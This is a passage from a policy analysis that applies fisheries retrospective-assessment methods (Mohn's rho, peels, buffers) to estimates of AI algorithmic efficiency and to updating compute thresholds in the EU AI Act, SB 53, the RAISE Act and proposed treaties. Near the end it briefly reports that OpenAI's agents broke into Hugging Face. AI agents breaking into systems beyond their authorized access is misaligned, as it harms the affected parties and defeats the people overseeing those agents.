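| Ho, Besiroglu and others | 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2025 | Text prediction in retrained models, extrapolated to 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 2025 | Length of tasks completed | 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6× |
| Scher | 2025 | Least compute for a fixed benchmark score | 16× |
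| Mertens and colleagues | 2026 | Benchmark scores, early 2023 to late 2024 | 3.5× |
| Patel and Han | 2026 | Benchmark scores of retrained models, 2019–2025 | 1.9× |

This is at most a revision across assessments, and even that comparison is loose. In fisheries, successive assessments estimate the same stock in the same year. Here the subject changes from images to text, and the period and the definition of efficiency also change between studies. The 2024 paper covered only pretraining, while the benchmark scores in several later studies also reflect post-training. Including post-training can raise the overall estimate even if the estimate for pretraining hasn't changed.

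Method explains the later estimates better than date does. Four of the six estimates since 2024 are above 2.7×, and all four come from models that developers had already released. The two lower ones come from experiments in which researchers retrained models themselves. Among the early estimates, only the first two cover the same subject, and the 2020 figure of 1.7× lies inside the 2022 estimate's interval.

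Two of the estimates for language models cover the same years, 2012 to 2023, and the later one is lower. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only 3,360× of the 22,000× implied by the 2024 paper. They suggest that the remaining factor of 6.5 could come from improvements they left out, such as better data, or from errors in their extrapolation.

People inside AI companies have also raised their estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who cited a rate of 1.68× per year from a 2020 paper and guessed in 2025 that the rate had reached about 4×. But Amodei thought progress had sped up since 2020, which would leave the old figure correct for its time.

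### Mohn's rho on a logarithmic scale

The formula for Mohn's rho can still express the size of a revision, purely as an illustration. Efficiency gains compound, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. Treating 3× as the earlier estimate and 6× as the later one gives

ρ = ln 3 / ln 6 − 1 = −0.39

The minus sign means the earlier estimate was lower. At 3× per year, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months, and at 6× it doubles every 4.6 months. Measured in doublings per year, the earlier growth rate is 39% below the later one.

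The result depends on which later estimate one uses. The value of ρ is −0.60 with Scher's 16× but +0.48 with the 2.1× from Gundlach and colleagues, so the direction of the revision reverses. Comparing −0.39 with the fishery bounds of −0.15 and 0.20 would also be a mistake, because Hurtado-Ferro and colleagues derived those bounds from repeated runs of the same assessment model.

### A real change in the rate

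Some of the rise may reflect faster progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and it dates the change to April 2024. Ho and colleagues found that growth increased at the same date, from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units per year. If better software caused part of this, a study of 2024 and 2025 should find faster efficiency gains than a study of earlier years, and both could be right.

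A real speed-up can also cause a true retrospective pattern if the method assumes a constant rate. Suppose efficiency tripled in 2022 and again in 2023, then grew ninefold each year after that. A researcher who assumes one rate for the whole period would get the following estimates.

| Data through the end of | Total gain since the start of 2022 | Estimated yearly gain for the whole period | True gain in the latest year |
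|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9× | 3.0× | 3× |
| 2024 | 81× | 4.3× | 9× |
| 2025 | 729× | 5.2× | 9× |
| 2026 | 6,561× | 5.8× | 9× |

The estimate for 2022 rises with every update and moves further from the true value of 3×. The estimate for the latest year rises too, but stays well below 9×. A fish model has the same fault when it assumes constant natural mortality after the true rate has changed. Letting the rate vary would fix it, but would leave less data for each period.

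### Old innovations measured at a larger scale

An innovation whose benefit grows with compute can raise later efficiency estimates even if nobody invents anything new. Developers switched from the LSTM to the Transformer in 2017 and 2018, but the estimated gain from the switch depends on how much compute they use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77× at the amounts of compute typical in 2017, and 352× for the switch to an early Transformer at 2023 amounts. The two figures don't compare exactly the same designs, but most of the difference comes from scale. Researchers in 2017 and 2023 could both have measured the same innovation correctly and still disagreed more than fourfold about its value.

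Byrnes illustrates the effect on a yearly rate with an example in which developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and then change nothing until 2025 except to train larger models. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in that time, a method that attributes the gain to the passage of time will show progress of 39% per year, even though the software has not changed since 2018.

Whether this will keep pushing estimates up depends on three things:

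- **The reference model.** The effect is largest in comparisons with something as old as an LSTM, and much smaller in the year-on-year comparisons that Davidson describes.
- **Growth in compute.** Gundlach and colleagues use a rate of 4.1× per year for notable models. If growth slows, old innovations gain value more slowly.
- **The kind of innovation.** When they undid the main improvements to the Transformer since 2017, its performance still rose with compute at nearly the same rate. Those improvements would look about equally valuable at any scale. Newer techniques, including reinforcement learning, were outside the study.

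Estimates from small experiments are the most likely to be revised later. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but gives a 4× gain at 10^25. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller size would miss nearly all of its value to a leading developer. Better data may instead help less at larger scales, as Patel and Han suspected. Repeating their experiment at a larger scale could therefore raise or lower the estimate.

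### Corrections to compute figures

A second possible cause of upward revision is that outsiders overestimate the compute behind new models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high.

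The disclosure prompted at least one outsider, Vladimir Nesov, to rework an estimate. Replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov then considered what would follow if the true figure were four times lower. One factor of two would come from using the equivalent of 25,000 chips instead of 50,000, and the other from using 16-bit arithmetic instead of the 8-bit arithmetic Nesov had assumed. A chip performs twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. So an outsider who knows exactly how many chips a company used, and for how long, can still be wrong by a factor of two by assuming the wrong number format.

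Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The company's figure includes post-training, according to backslashN's post. Many public estimates cover only pretraining, so they overestimate by more than a direct comparison suggests.

The effect of a correction on the efficiency rate depends on which models it applies to. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and two years later another model reaches the same capability with 10^24. The compute required has fallen 36-fold, or 6× per year. The table shows the rate outsiders would calculate if some of their compute figures were four times too high.

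| Overestimated model | Estimated compute, older model (FLOP) | Estimated compute, newer model (FLOP) | Apparent saving | Apparent yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 36× | 6× |
| Both | 1.44 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^24 | 36× | 6× |
| Newer only | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 9× | 3× |
| Older only | 1.44 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 144× | 12× |

If both figures are off by the same factor, the errors cancel out. If only the newer figure is too high, by a factor of four, and the models are two years apart, correcting it doubles the estimated annual rate from 3× to 6×. The effect is weaker over a longer period. With six years between the models, the same error would make a true rate of 6× look like 4.8×.

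Kaplan's disclosure doesn't by itself show that published efficiency rates are too low, because most of those rates use data that end in 2025 or earlier, and the 10^26 figure is about models from 2026. To revise the published rates, researchers would need to know whether the figures for older Claude models were wrong by a similar factor. Such errors would have less effect on the method used by Ho and colleagues, because it takes its slope from Llama models, whose developer publishes their size and training data. They would have more effect on a method that tracks the least compute needed to reach a given score. If a model's compute is overestimated, that method may miss that the model set a record, and correcting the figure would then steepen the trend.

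One correction also doesn't establish a pattern. For efficiency estimates to be revised upward repeatedly, the overestimates of compute would have to grow with each generation of models. That could happen if outsiders fill gaps by assuming that past growth in compute has continued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts this growth at about 5× per year for the most compute-intensive models. If a company's compute actually grew by 3× per year, guesses based on 5× would overstate it by a further factor of 1.67 each year. A true efficiency gain of 6× per year would then look like 3.6× until the company disclosed its figures.

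Anthropic may also be unusually efficient. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company can't see its rivals' figures but believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. If that's right, part of the correction reflects Anthropic's lead rather than the pace of the whole field.

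Differences between developers can reverse the apparent trend. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, compares Gopher, a 2021 model, with two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher reached the same score on one benchmark with roughly a tenth of their compute. Anyone who took these models as typical of their years would conclude that efficiency had fallen by a factor of three per year.

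Correcting compute figures can also lower an estimate, as it did with Scher's early result.

### Errors that would lower later estimates

Other errors make the newest models look too efficient, so better information would bring the estimates down. One source is training aimed at benchmarks, which can change the estimated rate a lot because a small gain in capability corresponds to a large increase in compute. If such training inflated the newest models' measured capability by 0.1 over two years on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, removing that inflation would cut their central estimate from about 6× per year to a little over 4×. A difference of 0.1 is about a tenth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The newsletter post from Epoch AI treats benchmark-focused training as a reason for only slightly more doubt about fast progress, because models carry over some of their skill to other work.

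Errors in the estimated difficulty of new benchmarks could cause a more regular pattern. Ho and colleagues probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, which would make models that score well on them look more capable than they are. As more models succeed, the estimated difficulty should fall, and the capability estimates for the models that succeeded first would tend to fall with it. Each new generation of benchmarks could repeat the process. A retrospective analysis would then show capability estimates for the newest models falling as data accumulated, as estimates of recent fish stocks often do.

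Epoch AI has changed the method behind its published index, which complicates any check for drift in one direction. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical model that gives better-justified margins of error. Scores from before and after the change differ because of the model as well as the data, so a proper test for drift would apply the new model to the old data.

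Uncounted compute behind distilled models, like errors in reported compute, distorts the yearly rate only if it affects newer models more than older ones. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI trained o3 partly on the outputs of GPT-4.5. But when Ho and colleagues added the models known to be distilled, their estimate fell from 6× to about 5× per year, so those models don't seem to be inflating it.

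Direct comparisons at a fixed scale also tend to give lower rates. Byrnes compared GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, with nanochat, a small language model that matches it. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes attributes about a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 works out at 1.9× per year, the same as in the experiment by Patel and Han. Epoch AI compared two larger models trained with equal amounts of compute, GPT-3 and OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b, and inferred a gain of 2–5× per year from their scores on a general knowledge test.

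These results are a reason to doubt the highest estimates, but they don't establish a downward drift. The nanochat comparison is at a scale too small for scale-dependent innovations to improve efficiency much, and it leaves out capabilities GPT-2 lacked. Nobody has measured the errors in either direction well enough to say which are larger. The direction of the next revision is therefore much harder to predict than for a New England cod stock, whose past assessments at least estimated the same quantity.

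### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR maintains a series of time-horizon estimates that would suit a retrospective analysis better. A model's time horizon is how long a person would typically need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. METR doesn't use training compute to calculate it, so errors in compute estimates can't affect the series.

Estimates of the speed-up in this series already differ. Ho and colleagues report that METR researchers found in 2025 that, during 2024, horizons might have begun doubling every four months instead of every seven, a speed-up of 75%. Epoch AI later put the speed-up at 40% and dated it to October 2024. The two analyses may differ in the models and tasks they include as well as in how much data they had, and only peels of one version could separate these causes. New estimates may also be getting less certain. Kinniment,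 Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Even a modest revision to the horizons would change an efficiency estimate built on them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use the relation

efficiency growth = horizon growth / ε − compute growth

All three growth rates are logarithmic, and ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1%. Suppose ε is 0.45 and compute grows fourfold per year. If horizons double every seven months, efficiency grows 3.5× per year. If METR revised the doubling time to six months, efficiency growth would be 5.4× per year. If the doubling time stayed at seven months but ε were revised to 0.40, it would be 4.9×. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated ε from only two families of models, Qwen 2.5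 and Llama 3.1, and they advise caution in applying it to others.

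## What one-sided error does to a compute threshold, and which corrections carry over

A regulator who updates a compute threshold each year by dividing it by an estimated efficiency gain builds any error in the estimate into the threshold. Call the estimated yearly gain g, the true gain g* and the starting threshold T. After t years the threshold is T / g^t, and each FLOP does the work of g*^t FLOP in the starting year. A developer can therefore stay under the threshold with effective compute of up to

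T · (g*/g)^t

Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP, the regulator believes efficiency triples each year, and it really grows sixfold.

| Year | Threshold (FLOP) | Threshold needed to keep pace (FLOP) | Effective compute allowed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^25 |

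If a regulator divides the threshold by three each year when the true gain is 6× per year, the rule allows eight times the intended effective compute after three years. If the regulator divides by six when the true gain is 3×, it allows only an eighth of the intended amount. If the regulator never updates the threshold, it allows 27 times the intended amount after three years at a true gain of 3× per year, and 216 times at 6×.

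The error compounds because the regulator calculates each threshold from the last one. Suppose that after three years, better evidence shows that the gain was 6× all along. If the regulator only starts dividing by six, the threshold stays eight times too high indefinitely. Recalculating from year 0 removes the error, but the threshold has to fall 48-fold in a single year, sixfold for the new year's gain and eightfold to correct the previous three years.

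Old data cause a separate error. Mertens and colleagues used models released up to March 2025, so a threshold based on their data and applied from September 2026 would be 18 months behind. Even if efficiency grows at a steady 3× per year, it rises by 3^1.5, or about 5×, in that time. A regulator can allow for this by projecting the estimate forward, as fisheries scientists do from the terminal year, but the projection also depends on an assumed growth rate. If the regulator assumes 3× per year and the true rate is 6×, the threshold is still 2.8 times too high.

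### What the rules provide for updating

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the Commission must amend this threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, using delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computation can be a reason to raise it, because it brings more developers over the existing one. The article sets no timetable or formula. The threshold hasn't changed since the Act entered into force in August 2024. In the two years after that, efficiency would have grown ninefold at 3× per year, or 36-fold at 6×.

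The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An outdated threshold therefore does less harm in the EU than it would if compute were the only test.

California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Only the Legislature can adopt a change. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make rules on the definitions directly.

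The law lists what the department must consider, including thresholds used elsewhere, simplicity, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, and whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them. The last of these favours a schedule announced in advance over a threshold that moves with each new study. The list doesn't include the accuracy of earlier efficiency estimates.

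New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires yearly reports from 2028 that include any recommended updates to the law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator can also make rules "as needed", a broader power than California gives its agency. But the threshold is in the statute, so changing it would probably require new legislation.

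None of these provisions requires a regulator to compare old efficiency estimates with newer ones, or to correct for a history of error. The proposal in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) does not include such a step either. It recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a review at least once a year. Anthropic had previously supported SB 53's 10^26 as a starting point. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about 25 months of efficiency gains at 3× per year, or 15 months at 6×.

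Another problem is that most efficiency studies count only pretraining, while California and New York include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a model's training compute. Suppose an older model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 10^24 of post-training, and a newer model matches it with 1.5 × 10^24 of each. Pretraining compute has fallen sixfold, but the total that counts under the law has fallen only 3.3-fold, so a regulator who divided the threshold by six would lower it too far.

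### Treaties that depend on a cap

Under a treaty that bans large training runs, underestimating efficiency gains could let a party or a covert project build a model the treaty is meant to prevent without exceeding the compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the scale of AI training and stopping dangerous AI research. If the research ban worked, it would reduce g* itself, so the cap wouldn't have to fall as fast.

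Lower caps are also harder to enforce. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre could account for its chips' activity and show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. If the cap falls eightfold, the unexplained hours must too. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

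Kaplan's disclosure about Claude's training compute prompted a discussion of this problem. backslashN worried that computers too small for inspectors to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods need a third as much compute, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

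We can use such figures to estimate how much time a treaty has. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and an unmonitored project could use 10^24 FLOP. Efficiency has to improve 100-fold before the project can reach the capability, which takes 4.2 years at 3× per year and 2.6 years at 6×. If a government planned on the slower rate and the faster one turned out to be correct, it would have 19 months less than it expected.

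### Rerunning old estimates

Nobody appears to have proposed fishery corrections for compute thresholds, so the adaptations considered here are extrapolations from fishery practice.

The retrospective analysis itself is the easiest part to adopt. A regulator would keep a dated copy of every efficiency estimate, along with the compute figures, benchmark scores and code behind it. It would also need to choose a quantity whose true value shouldn't change, such as the total efficiency gain between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. The yearly rate is less suitable because a real acceleration would change it.

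Refitting one model to data through mid-2025, the end of 2025 and mid-2026 would show whether newly released models keep moving the estimate for that period in one direction. Running each refit twice, once with the compute figures on file at the time and once with today's, would isolate the effect of corrections such as Anthropic's. Comparing old and new methods on identical data would isolate the effect of changes such as Epoch AI's new capability index.

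The regulator would need a bootstrap like Miller and Legault's to rule out chance. Even a significant pattern would only be a reason to look for a cause, and the regulator couldn't reliably use it to set the size of the correction.

### What the rho adjustment would do

The illustrative revision from 3× to 6× per year gave ρ = −0.39 on a logarithmic scale. The rho adjustment divides the latest estimate by 1 + ρ, so

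ln(adjusted gain) = ln 6 / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 2.92

and the adjusted gain is about 19× per year. Three years of dividing by 19 would lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to about 1.6 × 10^21, roughly an eighth of the compute in a typical training run for a notable model in 2023. If 6× was right, the threshold would be 30 times too strict.

The answer also depends on arbitrary choices. Using the gains themselves instead of their logarithms gives a ρ of −0.50 and an adjusted gain of 12×. Applying the logarithmic version to the two estimates for language models from 2012 to 2023, which fell from 2.7× to 2.1×, would lower 2.1× to about 1.7×.

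Fisheries scientists at least base their correction on an average of several peels of one model. A correction based on a single revision between two different studies assumes that the next study will differ from the latest by as much as the latest differed from the one before, and the evidence for drift doesn't support that assumption.

### Triggers, averages and buffers

A trigger like the one in the US Northeast would block this adjustment, because 19× is within the 1× to 50× range around the 6× estimate. But a trigger that requires a value above 50× would also block almost every justified correction.

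ICES and the assessors of Faroese stocks offer a more useful precedent, since they stop using an assessment that fails its tests. A regulator could decide in advance how wide the interval around the efficiency rate can be before the rate is too uncertain to set a threshold. The 95% interval from the 2024 study was already 1.8× to 6.3× per year. The upper end is 3.5 times the lower, and after three years of compounding, the highest threshold in the range would be 43 times the lowest.

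Averaging several models, as in Legault's Rose approach, would also be difficult. The seven estimates for language models since 2024 have a median of 3.5×, a geometric mean of 3.9× and an ordinary mean of 5.1×. After three years, the threshold based on the median would be three times the one based on the ordinary mean. Besides, Rose combines models of the same stock, whereas the efficiency studies measure different things. A regulator would do better to start with the studies whose definition fits the rule. For a capability-based threshold, those are the studies that count better data, distillation and post-training.

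A buffer is simpler, but a compounding error uses it up. If the regulator sets the threshold 25% lower than the estimate implies and then divides it by three each year when the true gain is sixfold, the margin lasts five months. A tenfold margin lasts about 40 months. The regulator could instead always divide by a high figure, but if the true gain is lower, the threshold becomes stricter every year.

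A regulator can avoid this by basing each threshold on measurements instead of on the previous threshold. It could choose a capability score that the original threshold was meant to catch, then check each year how much compute developers have needed to reach it. This is Scher's method for measuring catch-up progress. The table compares it with three simpler rules, assuming that the measurement is accurate but 18 months old and that the regulator projects it forward at 3× per year.

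| True gain per year | Fixed threshold | Divide by 3 each year | Divide by 6 each year | Measure and project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 3× | 27 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 6× | 216 | 8 | 1 | 2.8 |

The figures are the effective compute allowed after three years, as a multiple of what the regulator intended. With regular measurement, the error stays within a factor of three in all three cases, because a wrong rate compounds for only 18 months. It would stay within that range in later years, while the errors under the other rules would keep growing. A constant buffer makes sense for an error that doesn't compound. Measurement would introduce its own errors, though, including some from distillation and benchmark-focused training.

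### Strict errors expire

The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission treats overestimating biomass as a more serious error than underestimating it. The equivalent for a compute threshold would be to act quickly on evidence that efficiency has grown faster than expected and ask for more evidence before loosening the rule.

The case for this is stronger than in fisheries, because efficiency keeps rising. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold that is twice as strict as intended will become correct in 7.6 months without any change, while one that is twice as loose will be six times too loose after a year. The regulator can therefore correct an excessive cut by leaving the threshold where it is, as long as the cut was modest. The 30-fold error from the rho adjustment would take almost two years to disappear, even if efficiency rose 6× per year.

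In the meantime, more developers would have to comply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and a falling threshold would cover many more. Anthropic's proposal limits the number of developers affected by covering only those that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. With a test like that, a regulator can lower the compute threshold without covering universities and small companies. But the test would also exempt a small developer that trained a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as efficiency improves.

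### Testing a rule by simulation

Closed-loop simulation would carry over well because it doesn't require anyone to know the true rate. Huynh and colleagues simulated a separate cod stock for each plausible cause. A regulator could similarly simulate one industry in which progress has really accelerated, another in which outsiders overestimate the compute behind new models, and a third in which benchmark training inflates the scores. The regulator would then look for an updating rule that performs acceptably in all three.

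A fuller simulation would need to include developers' reactions to the rule. Some would train just below the threshold, and others might stop publishing compute figures once those figures could lower the threshold. The next efficiency estimate would then rely on a smaller and less representative set of models. The table above leaves out these effects, so it's only a first comparison.

Such a test could also save regulators effort. In simulations by Mazur and colleagues, lower catches helped cod even when ρ was misleading. Similarly, a simple schedule of steep cuts to the compute threshold might work as well as setting it from careful estimates.

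### Where the comparison fails

Every AI developer knows how much compute it used, whereas the number of cod in the sea is unknown to everyone. Most developers keep their compute figures secret. In the IT之家 report, McCandlish said that companies do so for competitive reasons and that Anthropic's disclosure had a competitive downside. Fishing crews also hide catches, but port monitors and observers can check some of them, and surveys provide evidence that doesn't depend on the fleet. If compute figures determined the threshold, developers near it would gain from making efficiency progress look slow. The resulting errors could all go in one direction, and a correction based on past errors would fail as soon as developers changed what they disclosed.

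AI has no equivalent of the research trawl. Outside groups test released models, but no one independently samples training runs. Even an invited evaluator can publish only part of what it learns. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The EU is in a stronger position because on 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand access to frontier models. But its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

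Capability also lacks an agreed unit, such as the tonne for fish. Prediction error after pretraining is hard to use as one. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan warns that each company measures it on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Two regulators could therefore agree on every model's compute and still disagree about the efficiency gain.

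Overfishing is often reversible, because many stocks grow back when managers cut the catch. Lowering a compute threshold that was set too high still matters for future models, but it doesn't erase knowledge of a training method or recall a model whose weights are already public.

How much harm an error does depends on what the threshold triggers. In California, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has to publish a report about each new model, and the heavier duties apply only if its revenue also exceeds $500 million, so covering a harmless model adds little burden. Under a treaty that bans training above a cap, the same mistake would stop useful work, while missing a dangerous model could be catastrophic. A buffer that suits one rule may be much too large or too small for the other.

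### Better figures instead of statistical corrections

Fisheries scientists use statistical corrections partly because they can't count the fish. A regulator who can require developers to report their compute can correct the error more directly. The most helpful data would be the comparisons between old and new training software that Davidson asks companies to publish, because they would show the yearly gain at the scale that matters for regulation.

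*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how they divided it among research, customers and other uses, with an estimated error rate. A third party would audit the figures. Dean and Larsen would start by including the disclosures in the frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them somewhere with stronger penalties for false statements. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Outsiders' estimates of one model's compute can be off by a factor of two or four.

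Their proposal covers how a company allocates its compute, not how much went into each model. An auditor could probably work out the amount per model from the same logs, but a regulator would have to ask for it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also includes compute allocation among the figures it offers to the public, and announces a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company. Yet Anthropic's June framework would bar evaluators from disclosing a model's size or cost, which outsiders could use to estimate its training compute. A confidential report to the regulator would avoid that conflict, but independent researchers then couldn't check the resulting efficiency estimate.

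Even with accurate compute figures, the regulator would have to judge whether two models are equally capable, which is a reason to regulate capability directly. Anthropic's framework says a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. McCandlish likewise argued that rules should consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and he said the break-in fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold.

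Capability tests have their own weaknesses. They need a model that is at least partly trained, so a developer can't know before training whether a rule will apply, although California's law treats knowing in advance as preferable. Companies can train models to do well on the tests, and Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. A compute count is much harder to dispute and is available before training starts.

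The EU uses both a compute presumption and designation by capability. A regulator could go further by setting a low compute threshold, using it only to decide which models need testing, and then using the test results to decide which models face heavier duties. An error in the efficiency estimate would then mostly change the number of tests. But the regulator would need enough evaluators to run them, and developers would still escape testing if the threshold fell too far behind efficiency gains.
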